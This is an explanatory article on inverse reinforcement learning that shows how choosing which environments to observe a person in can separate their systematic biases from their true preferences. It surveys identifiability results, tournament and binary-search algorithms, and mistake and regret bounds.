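# Choosing environments to separate a person's biases from their preferences

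## Why can't one situation show what a person wants?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what a person values from what they do. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000, but economists had already been working on much the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest application they know of used 110 million trips to estimate the route preferences of Google Maps users. Most of this work assumes that people choose well, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, and one situation rarely shows whether a choice came from a mistake or an unusual taste. One remedy is to let the learner (the researcher or algorithm making the inference) choose which situations to observe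 the person in.

Suppose someone leaves work hungry and can walk two minutes to one restaurant or ten minutes to another with better reviews. They go to the closer one. They may like its food more. They may prefer the food at the farther one but dislike the walk. They may be short-sighted, giving extra weight to whatever they can have right now. Or they may wrongly believe that the farther one is closed. All four explanations predict the same choice, so watching the person make it every Monday for a year would not show which one is right.

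Changing the situation would. The table gives the restaurant that each explanation predicts after three different changes.

| Explanation | Both restaurants two minutes away | Person learns that both are open | Both restaurants half an hour further off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the mediocre food | mediocre | mediocre | mediocre |
| Dislikes the extra walk | better | mediocre | mediocre |
| Gives extra weight to what is immediate | better | mediocre | better |
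| Thinks the better one is closed | mediocre | better | mediocre |

In the last column, someone who dislikes walking still faces eight extra minutes, so nothing changes for them. A short-sighted person now has to wait for either meal, so neither has the appeal of being immediate. Psychologists model this with hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply over the first short delay and slowly after that. A hyperbolic discounter may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

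In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) asked 31 people to explain a similar puzzle. On a small map, a figure nearly reaches a vegetarian café, then turns into a doughnut shop, although another branch of the same shop was closer to the start. The participants were told nothing about the figure's knowledge or habits. Their common explanations were that the figure didn't know the closer branch was open, that it liked the second branch more or, less often, that it gave in to temptation. Another 50 people saw three episodes in which the figure chose doughnuts twice and the café once. Of these, 54% (±7 points) judged that it preferred the café, and a computer model that allowed for temptation put the probability at 59%. A model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. The extra episodes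 gave reason to doubt that simply counting choices reveals a preference, but they left both the people and the model that allowed for temptation close to an even split.

### The parts of the problem

Researchers usually describe the person's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the person is in some state, such as a street corner, and takes an action, such as turning left. The dynamics are the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and "Markov" means that these depend only on the current state and action. A reward function R gives each state a number for how much the person values being there (some papers give a number to each pair of state and action instead). A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. The environment consists of the states, the actions and the dynamics, but not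 the reward.

A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state, and an optimal policy maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards. People don't always follow optimal policies, so we need a way to connect what they value to what they do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe this connection with a planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and irrationality. A bias is a systematic way the planner departs from maximising the reward.

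Many inverse reinforcement learning methods assume a Boltzmann-rational person, who picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. This assumption accounts for random errors but not for systematic biases. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) gives the example of a graduate student who loses sleep over a deadline and then misses it. The student probably underestimated how long the paper would take and wanted to finish earlier. But a method that models only random error has no basis for favoring this explanation over the opposite one, in which the student overestimated the time and wanted to finish even later.

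Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function R from the environment and the policy, or from some trajectories, which are records of the states the person passed through and the actions they took. Researchers normally assume what the planner is.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

Part of the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that an optimal agent with reward R behaves in every environment like one with reward αR + c, for any positive number α and any constant c. Adding c to every state adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, where γ is the discount factor, and multiplying by α rescales every value, so the ranking of policies stays the same. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states express the same preferences as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh call this representational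 unidentifiability. They also use the term for constant rewards, which fit every possible observation because an agent that values all states equally may do anything.

How much ambiguity remains depends on the set-up. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), each task adds a known reward to the person's own, which provides a unit of measurement. If a bonus of 0.3 is just enough to make someone switch restaurants, the restaurants differed by 0.3 in units of the bonus. Only a constant added to all the person's rewards remains unknown. With a Boltzmann-rational person, the scale of the rewards also affects behaviour, because larger rewards make errors rarer, but a learner can infer the scale from the errors only if it already knows how noisy the person's choices are.

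Experimental unidentifiability, as Amin and Singh call it, matters more. Two rewards can differ in substance and still make the same policy optimal in a given environment. They illustrate this with a grid of squares with walls, in which an agent can step in four directions or stay where it is. From every square, the agent takes a shortest path to a square labelled x. It may be rewarded only at x, or it may also receive a smaller reward at a second square, y, which it passes through whenever a shortest path to x allows. Watching the agent longer in this maze can't show which is true, because the learner already has the complete policy.

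With the walls moved, the same agent's behavior rules out some of these rewards. In one maze, its route shows that y is worth something. In another, it goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. With a discount factor of 0.8, which Amin and Singh use in their simulations, seven extra steps shrink a reward to about 0.21 of its size (0.8^7). If the squares on the way are worth nothing, an optimal agent that picks y over x must value y at no less than about a fifth of x. The original maze also puts an upper limit on y's value, because there the agent left y and walked on to x.

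In general, if a policy is optimal, then the action it chooses in each state is worth at least as much as every alternative. Each of these comparisons is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, so one environment confines the reward to a region bounded by flat faces. A second environment gives a second region, and the true reward lies where the two overlap. If the learner can build any environment, a binary search shrinks the overlap quickly.

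Noise in the person's choices doesn't remove the need for more than one situation. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the demonstrator is noisily optimal and that the learner knows the noise level. In their setting, demonstrations under one fixed set of dynamics determine some components of the reward but give no information about others, however many demonstrations the learner collects. Earlier results they build on show that two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can be enough to determine the rest.

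So far we have assumed that the planner is known. The bound on y, for example, used a discount factor of 0.8. With 0.9, the same walk implies that y is worth at least 0.48 of x, more than twice as much. When the planner is unknown, different assumptions about it can therefore imply different rewards for the same behaviour. In a more extreme case, an agent that maximises R and an agent that minimises −R act identically in every environment, so no arrangement of walls can separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann count this as a further kind of unidentifiability, beyond the two that Amin and Singh named, and prove that behaviour alone leaves the reward undetermined when the planner is unknown. The restaurant table could be used to separate four explanations because it listed only those four.

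Economists describe the same problem as having too few equations for the number of unknowns. Rawat and Rust count the unknown numbers in the reward function, the discount factor and the person's beliefs about the dynamics, and compare that count with how many numbers can be observed from the person's policy. For a grid of 100 squares with five actions, their formulas give 50,401 unknowns and 400 observed quantities. Researchers close the gap by adding restrictions, and a common and strong one is rational expectations, the assumption that people's beliefs about the dynamics are correct. In the restaurant case, this assumption would rule out the false belief before anyone looked at the data.

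Under some restrictions, observing a person in different situations can help a learner infer what they want. In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring and Daljord (2018) studied variation that changes a person's future payoffs but not their current ones, roughly as moving a distant restaurant does. They found that each such comparison narrows the discount factor, which measures how patient the person is, to a finite set of values, sometimes more than one. Many economists had thought that this variation determined the discount factor exactly. A present-biased person has two unknown discount factors, an ordinary one and an extra penalty on everything that isn't immediate. For this person, a learner needs at least two such comparisons, according to *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025).

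Distorted perception can be harder still to detect. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider someone who chooses repeatedly among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. For example, a diner might register half of all good meals as bad. At a restaurant where 80% of meals are good, this diner registers only 40% as good, and so behaves as an accurate diner would at a restaurant where 40% are good. If the two start from the same beliefs and choose by the same rule, an observer who sees only their choices can do no better than guess which is which. Secretly spoiling some meals wouldn't help the observer tell them apart, because both diners register a bad meal as bad. It does help detect confirmation bias, where people discount evidence against what they already believe. After enough spoiled meals, an unbiased diner gives up on the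 restaurant, while a strongly biased one keeps going back.

### Watching, updating and choosing again

The rest of this literature develops a procedure that repeats in rounds. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fix the number of rounds. In each round, the learner chooses an environment from an allowed set, watches the person act in it, and re-estimates the reward from everything seen so far. It then uses the new estimate to choose the next environment. In their example, a person in a maze walks to the nearest of three goal squares while avoiding lava. An observer who watches only that maze will learn about only one goal. After three mazes chosen this way, their algorithm had located all three goals and most of the lava.

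The restaurant table shows why the order matters. Suppose the learner first puts both restaurants two minutes away and the person switches to the better one. That rules out the taste for mediocre food and the false belief, so announcing the opening hours would be pointless. Moving both restaurants half an hour further away will separate the two remaining explanations. If the person had stayed with the mediocre restaurant, the announcement would have been the useful next step, though strictly speaking it changes the person's beliefs rather than the environment. Two changes are enough in either case.

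But re-estimating the reward always requires a planner, and the loop doesn't check it. Amin and Singh assume an optimal agent, and the Bayesian version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' algorithm assumes a Boltzmann-rational one. Villin and colleagues' main guarantees also require a known noise level.

Economists who study preference elicitation instead ask people questions, such as whether being in a certain state is worth at least some amount. Amin and Singh rule such questions out and let the learner infer only from behaviour. Amin and colleagues assume that people cannot state their reward function directly. In driving, their example, courtesy towards pedestrians and other cars is hard to spell out but easy enough to show. Other researchers had the learner ask what the person would do in a particular state. The answers fill gaps in the policy, but the dynamics stay the same, so this cannot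 remove experimental unidentifiability.

Watching a person act in different environments makes sense when changing the environment is easier than getting a demonstration. Villin and colleagues give the example of a robotics laboratory, where staff can easily change an object's weight or friction but need a skilled operator for every demonstration. Watching alone also gives up evidence that a question might supply. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Asking could reveal the wish directly, but a learner that can only watch has to find a situation in which the wish affects a choice, perhaps one where smokers must order their cigarettes a week ahead.

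## How few environments suffice if the person is optimal and any environment can be built?

The learner's task is easiest when the person always chooses optimally, the learner can connect the states in any way it likes, and it sees the person's complete policy in each environment, including what they would do in states they never reach. Amin and Singh proved that the number of environments needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. With 100 states, 20 environments are enough to learn every reward to within 1% of the gap between the best and the worst. A year later, Amin and colleagues needed only a single environment, in which the person acts several times, each time with different bonuses and penalties attached to the states. Seven repetitions give similar accuracy.

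### Contests and gambles

The 2016 algorithm first looks for the state that the person values most. Take two states, s and s′. The learner builds an environment in which one action keeps the person where they are and another moves them to the other state of the pair. Someone who stays in s for good collects R(s) at every step, and someone who moves to s′ and stays there collects R(s′) at every step. So a person who stays in s values it at least as much as s′. The discount factor makes no difference, because it shrinks both streams of reward alike. (In the maze with squares x and y, the conclusion did depend on it.)

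The pairs don't affect one another, so with d states the learner can run d/2 of these contests in one environment. The winners meet in the next environment, as in a knockout tournament, and after about log₂ d rounds one state is left. A second tournament finds the worst state in the same way. If the person has more than two actions, the learner makes the extra actions copies of the two it needs.

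The algorithm then compares every other state with the best and worst states, which the learner makes inescapable. In each remaining state, the person can stay for good or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If we rescale the rewards so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, the gamble is worth 1 − α per step. The person values the state at no more than 1 − α if they gamble and at no less than 1 − α if they stay. The learner raises α after a gamble and lowers it after a stay, and each choice halves the range of possible values.

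Suppose there are four restaurants, A to D, with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first environment offers a choice between A and B and another between C and D, and the person chooses B and D. In the second, the person chooses D over B, so D is the best. Two more environments identify A as the worst. If rewards are rescaled so that A is worth 0 and D is worth 1, B is worth 1/3 and C is worth 2/3, but the learner doesn't know this yet. In the fifth environment, the person can stay at B or C, or leave either one for an even gamble between A and D. They gamble at B and stay at C, so B is worth less than 1/2 and C more. In the sixth, the gamble at B has a 1/4 chance of D and the gamble at C has a 3/4 chance. The person now stays at B and gambles at C, so B is worth between 1/4 and 1/2, and C between 1/2 and 3/4.

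The gamble is an old idea from utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a rational agent's choices between lotteries determine its utilities up to a positive scale and a shift. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) extended this result to lotteries between whole trajectories. Amin and Singh added a way to pose the choice for all states at once through the layout of an environment.

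With 100 states, the two tournaments take 7 rounds each, and 6 gambles then estimate the value of every other state to within 0.01, for a total of 20 environments. A million states would take 46. In general, the algorithm needs at most a constant multiple of log(d/ε) environments, where d is the number of states and ε is the largest error the learner will accept in any state. The guarantee doesn't cover a person who values all states equally.

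### A binary search with bonuses

The 2017 algorithm compares the person's own reward R(s) in each state s with a known task reward b(s) that the learner adds in each task. The learner picks one state as a reference, gives it no task reward, and sets the person's own reward there to zero, which is allowed because adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change which behavior is optimal. In every other state, the person can stay forever or move permanently to the reference state. Staying in s is worth R(s) + b(s) per step and leaving is worth 0, so an optimal person stays if the sum is positive and leaves if it is negative.

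The learner keeps this environment fixed and changes only the task rewards, searching for the point at which the person would switch. Suppose the person's own reward for some state is 0.3 and the learner knows only that it lies between −1 and 1.

| Task | Task reward | Value of staying, per step | Choice | Own reward must lie in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | stays | [0, 1] |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | leaves | [0, 0.5] |
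| 3 | −0.25 | 0.05 | stays | [0.25, 0.5] |
| 4 | −0.375 | −0.075 | leaves | [0.25, 0.375] |

Each task's reward is the negative of the current interval's midpoint. After n tasks the interval has width 2/2ⁿ, so its midpoint is off by at most 1/2ⁿ. The error can be as large as 0.016 after six tasks but is at most 0.008 after seven, so guaranteeing an accuracy of 0.01 takes seven tasks. In this example, the seventh task leaves the interval from 0.297 to 0.3125, with a midpoint of 0.305. Three more tasks would bring the error below 0.001. This is Theorem 1 of *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by which the learner can find every component of the reward to within ε after O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations.

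The number of states doesn't appear in this formula. The learner can set a different task reward in each state, and what the person does in one state doesn't affect what staying is worth in another. So each state has its own binary search, and a single demonstration of the full policy gives a yes-or-no answer for all of them. With 100 states the learner gets 99 answers per task, and with a million it gets 999,999, but it needs seven tasks either way. The saving depends on the learner choosing the tasks, since somebody else could pick tasks that test only one state at a time. The formula for the 2016 algorithm has an extra log d because the algorithm has no outside unit to measure against, so it has to find the best and worst states before it can measure anything else.

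Amin and colleagues assume that the learner sees the person's state occupancy, the discounted share of time they spend in each state. This is enough for the learner to do without the policy itself. In their environment, the person starts in a random state other than the reference, and occupancy is counted only after the first move. If the share for a state s is zero, the person must have left s immediately when they started there.

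The learner needs many more observations if it sees only single trajectories instead of the person's whole policy. Skalse and colleagues show that an optimal person's trajectories reveal their policy only in the states the person visits. In the stay-or-leave environment, someone who starts in s either remains there or goes to the reference state and remains there, so the learner gets the answer to one question from each trajectory. Seven questions about each of 99 states take 693 trajectories, even if the learner can choose where the person starts. This matters in practice because later algorithms, such as that of Kleine Buening and colleagues, observe just one trajectory in each environment they choose.

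The only bound Amin and colleagues prove for trajectories is in a different setting, where the learner doesn't choose the tasks and receives a demonstration after each mistake. Their bound on the number of mistakes is of order d² log(d/ε) with full occupancies and roughly d²/ε², ignoring logarithms, with trajectories. When the dynamics are random, one trajectory is only a sample of where a policy leads, so the learner has to average over batches of mistakes whose size grows with 1/ε². Ten times the accuracy then takes about a hundred times as many demonstrations. The stay-or-leave environment has no randomness after the start, so extra demonstrations are needed there only because every state has to be visited.

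### What no task can reveal

Task rewards leave only a constant unknown (Proposition 1 of the 2017 paper). No observation can reveal the constant, because adding a constant to the reward never changes the ranking of policies.

Now suppose that two reward functions, R and R′, differ by more than a constant. Then there must be two states, i and j, for which R puts j further above i than R′ does. Say that j is 0.5 better than i under R and only 0.2 better under R′. The learner builds an environment in which a person in i can stay there or move to j for good, and adds a task reward of 0.35 to i. A person with reward R moves and a person with reward R′ stays. A task reward anywhere between 0.2 and 0.5 would do, and such a gap exists for any two rewards that differ by more than a constant. (Amin and colleagues use the task reward −R′ instead, which makes all policies equally good for the second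 person but not for the first.)

Without task rewards, the learner can't recover the scale of a person's rewards either. One person might value a restaurant at 0.2 and home at 0, while another values them at 0.4 and 0. Rescaling rewards never changes the ranking of policies, so the two behave alike in any environment the learner could build. Adding the same task reward of −0.3 at the restaurant for both people separates them. The restaurant is then worth −0.1 to the first person, who leaves, and 0.1 to the second, who stays. Task rewards also let the learner recognise someone who values all states equally, because that person follows only the task reward.

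Amin and Singh show that if any environment can be built, an optimal person's behavior identifies their reward up to scale and shift. Any two rewards can be rescaled so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. If both have the same best and worst states but some other state is worth 0.4 under one and 0.6 under the other, a choice between that state and an even gamble between the best and worst separates them, because the gamble is worth 0.5 under both. If their best or worst states differ, a choice between the states in dispute gives them different sets of optimal policies.

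Both results assume that the person's rewards depend only on states. If rewards can also depend on moves between states, less of the reward can be identified. For any function Φ that gives each state a number, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′ leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. This is because the added terms cancel along any path, except for −Φ of the starting state, which is the same whatever the person does next. Adding a task reward therefore doesn't reveal the change. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) shows that, apart from positive linear transformations, these are the only changes certain to preserve optimal policies when nothing else is known about the environment. If the reward depends only on the state where the person arrives, Φ must be the same for every state, so the change can only add a constant. Skalse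 and colleagues point out that restricting rewards this way is an assumption about the person and may not be warranted.

### What the person and the learner must be like

Exact optimality is the most important assumption, because a binary search never rechecks an earlier answer. Suppose the person with a reward of 0.3 slips in the first task and leaves. The learner now believes that the reward lies between −1 and 0. In the next six tasks the person chooses correctly and stays every time, so the estimate ends up at −0.008, supposedly accurate to within 0.01. The choices also become harder as the search continues. In the seventh task of the original example, staying is better than leaving by only 0.003 per step, on a scale from −1 to 1. Repeating each task would help against random slips, but someone with a systematic bias could give the same wrong answer every time.

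A person who makes random errors of a known kind can be easier to learn from than an optimal person. An optimal person's choice shows only which option is better. If a person makes worse errors less often, the frequency of each choice also shows how much better one option is than another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a Boltzmann-rational person who allows for their own future errors when valuing an action. They prove that this person's policies in two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant.

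Two environments can be enough, as a count of equations shows. On the earlier grid of 100 squares and five actions, one policy supplies 400 numbers. With known dynamics and a known discount factor, the only unknowns are the 500 rewards, so 100 numbers stay free. These correspond to how much the person values being in each square, including what follows from being there. A second environment has its own 100 unknown values, but both environments must imply the same 500 rewards, which gives 500 equations for the 200 unknown values. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned this into a test that a learner can run on two environments before anyone acts in them. The two environments are enough exactly when 199 of the equations are independent, which is the maximum because a constant added to every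 reward always stays undetermined.

So two environments can be enough for a noisy person, while an optimal person takes 20. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the learner must know the noise level and the exact probability of every choice, and estimating those probabilities takes many demonstrations. Small errors in the estimates can also cause large errors in the reward if the two environments are too similar. Villin and colleagues note that this work left open how to choose the dynamics so that few demonstrations are enough.

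Both the learner and the person must also know the dynamics. Someone who doesn't realise that they can leave a state will stay there whatever the task reward is, and the learner will infer that they value that state highly. For the gambles, the person must also know the probability α and weigh it correctly.

The task reward must be on the same scale as the person's own reward, because the two are added together. If the person with a reward of 0.3 gives a task reward only half its stated weight, they switch at −0.6 instead of −0.3, and the learner concludes that the state is worth 0.6. The learner can't detect this error from the person's choices, because someone who values the state at 0.6 and gives the task reward its full weight behaves identically. In the driving example of Amin and colleagues, the task reward might be for parallel parking. It is easy to assign a number to a successful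 park, but much harder to know how much courtesy the driver would trade for it. The 2016 algorithm avoids this problem by measuring rewards only against the person's own best and worst states, and the 2017 paper notes that a slightly more complex proof of its theorem works without task rewards.

Finally, the learner must be free to build any environment. For the contests, it must be able to move a person between any two states in a single step, which it can't do by placing walls in a maze. Some things people care about are beyond their control in every realistic environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the states include a variable that depends only on its own past, such as the weather, then no number of noisily optimal demonstrators in different environments will identify the reward. A person may love sunny days, but if nothing they do affects the weather, this preference doesn't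 change their choices. A learner with complete freedom could avoid this problem by building an environment in which one action makes the sun come out, but Amin and Singh themselves consider this degree of control unrealistic.

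## What can be guaranteed when the learner has little or no choice of environment?

A psychologist can move the walls of a mouse's maze but can't let the mouse jump from one corner to another. Amin and Singh therefore also studied a learner who must pick environments from a fixed menu. A learner has even less control when somebody else sets the tasks, or when the learner only receives recordings of a person in two or three places. The results for menus and for tasks set by others assume an optimal person, while those for recordings assume a noisily optimal one.

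### Choosing from a menu

Even after trying every environment on a limited menu, the learner may be left with several rewards that fit. So the aim becomes to rule out as many as possible with few environments. Amin and Singh keep track of the set K of rewards that fit every observation so far. Suppose the person follows policy π in some environment. Write P_a for the transition probabilities under action a, and P_π for those under the actions that π chooses. A reward R fits this observation if, for every action a,

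(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of starting in each state and following π. Multiplying it by P_π − P_a compares taking π's action now with taking action a now, following π afterwards in both cases. A reward belongs to K if it passes this test in every observed environment and each state's reward lies within known limits.

The size of K measures how much the learner still doesn't know. Amin and Singh measure this size by volume or, more generally, by the probability that a reward drawn from the learner's prior lies in K. For each environment on the menu, the learner finds the policy it might observe that would shrink K the least. It then chooses the environment where this worst case shrinks K the most.

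Suppose 12 equally likely rewards remain and the menu has three mazes. In the first maze, six of the rewards predict one policy and six predict another, so the learner will rule out six whatever happens. In the second, ten predict one policy and two predict another, so the learner might rule out ten but is only guaranteed to rule out two. In the third, the rewards split into three groups of four, each predicting a different policy, so the learner is certain to rule out eight. The greedy rule picks the third maze.

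The greedy rule looks only one step ahead, so a longer plan could do better. But the rule can't do much worse than the best plan, because the volume removed is submodular, meaning that observations have diminishing returns. An observation that would rule out eight of the 12 rewards today can never rule out more than eight later, and may rule out only three if another maze has already eliminated the other five. So if some plan of n experiments is guaranteed to remove a certain volume, there is always a next environment that closes at least 1/n of the remaining gap to that target. Each greedy choice therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/n of the gap, and B choices leave at most e^(−B/n) of it.

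Amin and Singh's Theorem 5 guarantees that after n ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is the total volume of possible rewards at the start, the greedy learner has removed at least as much volume as the best plan of n experiments can guarantee, minus ε. With V = 1, n = 5 and ε = 0.01, this takes 24 experiments. If the best five-experiment plan is sure to rule out 95% of the rewards, 24 greedy choices are sure to rule out at least 94%.

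However, volume is a loose measure of accuracy when there are many states. With 100 states, a cube with 1% of the original volume has sides 95.5% as long as the original's, so the learner could rule out 99% of all rewards and still know almost nothing about the reward of any single state. Halving the range of every state's reward means shrinking the volume by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. At that precision, ln(V/ε) is about 69, so under the guarantee the greedy learner could need up to about 70 times as many experiments as the best plan.

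### Ten-by-ten mazes

The rule did better in simulation than this calculation might suggest. Amin and Singh used grids of 100 squares in which the learner could only add or remove walls. One random square was worth 10 to a simulated optimal agent, five were worth 1 and the other 94 were worth nothing. The learner had to find the six valuable squares and work out that five were worth a tenth as much as the best one. They measured the largest error in any square, averaged over 20 runs.

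The experiment compared the greedy rule with two random ones. The first random rule included each possible wall with probability one half, so its mazes were all about half full. The second drew a separate wall density for each row and column, which gave more varied mazes. The greedy learner drew ten mazes in this second way and picked the most promising, judging by 1,000 rewards sampled from K, so its only advantage over the second rule was that it could choose among ten mazes.

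| Choice of mazes | Number of mazes | Largest error (rewards run from 0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single maze out of 100 | 1 | more than 5 |
| Better of the two random rules | 25 | 0.97 |
| Greedy | 16 | 0.97 |
| Greedy | 25 | 0.27 |

An error of 0.97 is about the size of the smaller rewards, so the learner might still be missing one of them. The random rules also seemed to have stopped improving, perhaps because the learner could get no more information from typical random mazes. A learner that could build any environment would need 20 of them to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 on this scale.

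These errors depend on both the choice of mazes and how the learner picked a reward from K, which still contained many at the end. It chose the reward that made the agent's actions look best compared with the alternatives, after subtracting a penalty for large rewards. The penalty favours rewards that are zero in most squares, which suits a test where 94 of the 100 squares have zero reward. Smaller penalties changed the results little, but with a penalty about twice as large, the learner began to conclude that every square had zero reward.

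Amin and Singh repeated the comparison with trajectories in place of full policies, but plotted the errors without giving numbers. To estimate how much a maze would reveal, the greedy learner filled in arbitrary actions for the squares that the agent hadn't visited. This keeps the calculation manageable, but a wrong guess can make the learner treat the true reward as ruled out.

Villin and colleagues also choose from a fixed menu, but they assume a noisily optimal person and select by information gain.

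### When somebody else sets the tasks

Amin and colleagues go further and let "nature" choose both the environment and the task reward, possibly to make the problem as hard as possible for the learner. The learner proposes a policy for each task. If the policy's value is within ε of the best, the person accepts it and shows the learner nothing. Otherwise the learner has made a mistake, and the person shows what they would have done. The aim is to make few mistakes, however many tasks there are.

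The person has to recognise when a policy is bad. Amin and colleagues say that if the person fails to notice a poor policy, it arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. This is a normative assumption, and it matters once the person may be biased.

Their algorithm surrounds the possible rewards with an ellipsoid, the equivalent of an ellipse in any number of dimensions:

1. The learner takes the centre of the ellipsoid as its estimate of the person's reward.
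2. For each new task, it adds the task reward to this estimate and proposes the best policy for the sum.
3. If the person accepts, the ellipsoid stays the same.
4. If the person objects, the learner compares the state occupancy of the person's policy with that of its own. It cuts the ellipsoid in half through the centre and keeps the half whose rewards favour the person's policy more than the estimate did. It then fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around that half.

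Suppose the learner doesn't know the rewards of two restaurants, A and B, which each lie between −1 and 1, and home is worth 0. The ellipsoid starts as a circle of radius √2 centred on zero. Nature attaches a task reward of −0.3 to A and offers a choice between A and home. The learner's estimate for A is 0, so it proposes staying at home. But A is worth 0.6 to the person, who objects and goes there. The learner discards every reward in which A is worth less than 0. The smallest ellipse around the remaining half-circle has 77% of the circle's area, and at its centre, A is worth 0.47.

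If ε is 0.1, the learner could have drawn a stronger conclusion from the objection, that A is worth more than 0.4. But cuts through the centre are enough to limit the number of mistakes.

When the learner makes a mistake, its policy is at least as good as the person's under its estimated reward, but worse by more than ε under the true reward. The true reward is therefore always in the half that the learner keeps. Under every discarded reward, the difference in value between the two policies is wrong by more than ε. Two occupancies can differ by at most 2 when the differences are summed over all states, so a discarded reward must be wrong by more than ε/2 in at least one state. The learner therefore never discards a reward that is within ε/2 of the true reward in every state.

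The ellipsoid can therefore never shrink below a certain volume, yet every mistake shrinks it. With d unknown rewards, each cut multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). The ellipsoid starts as a ball of radius √d and always has at least the volume of a ball of radius ε/4. Dividing the logarithm of the ratio of these volumes by the loss per cut gives at most

2d(d+1) ln(4√d/ε)

mistakes. This is Theorem 2 of the paper, usually shortened to O(d² log(d/ε)). With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 220 × 4.84, or about 1,065 mistakes.

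Amin and colleagues also prove that any algorithm can be forced to make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. In their proof, each question concerns one state, and nature chooses the task reward so that the person's preference could equally well go either way, so the learner guesses wrong about half the time. After each round of d questions, the learner knows every reward about twice as precisely, and nature starts again with finer questions. This is the earlier binary search, except that the learner can no longer ask about all the states at once.

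| Unknown rewards | ε | Tasks needed if the learner chooses | Average mistakes nature can force | Most mistakes the ellipsoid algorithm can make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 4 | at least 5 | 1,065 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 7 | at least 12 | 1,571 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 7 | at least 123 | about 164,000 |

The columns define ε differently. When the learner chooses, ε is the largest error in any state's reward, and when nature chooses, it is the loss that the person tolerates. Even so, adding states clearly has no effect when the learner chooses, but it multiplies the number of mistakes at least tenfold in the last row when nature chooses. The upper limits are worst cases, and ordinary tasks could lead to far fewer mistakes.

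If the learner sees only trajectories, the rules need two changes. First, the person judges each action instead of the result, because a single run may go badly through bad luck. An action is a mistake if it is worth over ε less than the best one available. Second, the person takes over from the state where the learner went wrong, because a demonstration from the beginning might never reach that state. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.1, a demonstration of 48 steps is long enough. A similar proof limits the number of cuts to about 1,300 for ten states, but each cut now requires a batch of mistakes, which accounts for the 1/ε² factor.

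### Counting lost value instead of mistakes

The lower limit on mistakes grows with d and the upper limit with d². Later researchers found tighter limits for a related measure, the total value lost. Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, consider a navigation service that recommends a route and then sees which one the driver takes. The service doesn't choose the possible routes, and the driver always takes the best one. The loss is the total value the driver would give up by following all T recommendations.

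Traditional cutting methods, including the ellipsoid method, are designed to find one good cut quickly and don't guarantee that later cuts will also be good. Gollapudi and colleagues instead use the centre of gravity of a slightly enlarged version of the remaining set as their estimate, which keeps the total loss to at most order d log T.

Other algorithms have limits that don't depend on T. The best of these limits grew in proportion to d until Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, found one that grows only with √d. If the person's reward vector and the vectors describing the options have length at most 1, the expected total loss is at most a constant times √d. No algorithm can improve on √d by more than a constant factor. But the constant in Sakaue's guarantee is 2²¹, so for d = 10 the limit is about 6.6 million, although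 the loss from a single recommendation is at most 2. The theorem establishes how the loss grows with the number of unknowns, but the guarantee is of little practical use to a driver. It also allows an endless series of ever smaller mistakes.

Both results hold only if the driver chooses perfectly. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) allows the driver's choices to fall short of the best by a total of Δ, which adds a term of order √(Δ d log T) to a limit on the loss that is otherwise of order d log T. However, according to *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026), earlier limits with this square root compare the recommendations with what the user chose rather than with the best option. If a driver habitually takes a slow road, recommending that road is therefore enough to meet these limits.

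### Why few mistakes don't reveal the reward

A learner can stop making mistakes without knowing what the person wants. Suppose the learner is given the same task every day. It makes one mistake, sees what the person does and copies that from then on, so it makes no more mistakes. But it knows no more about the reward than it would from watching the person's full behaviour in one environment.

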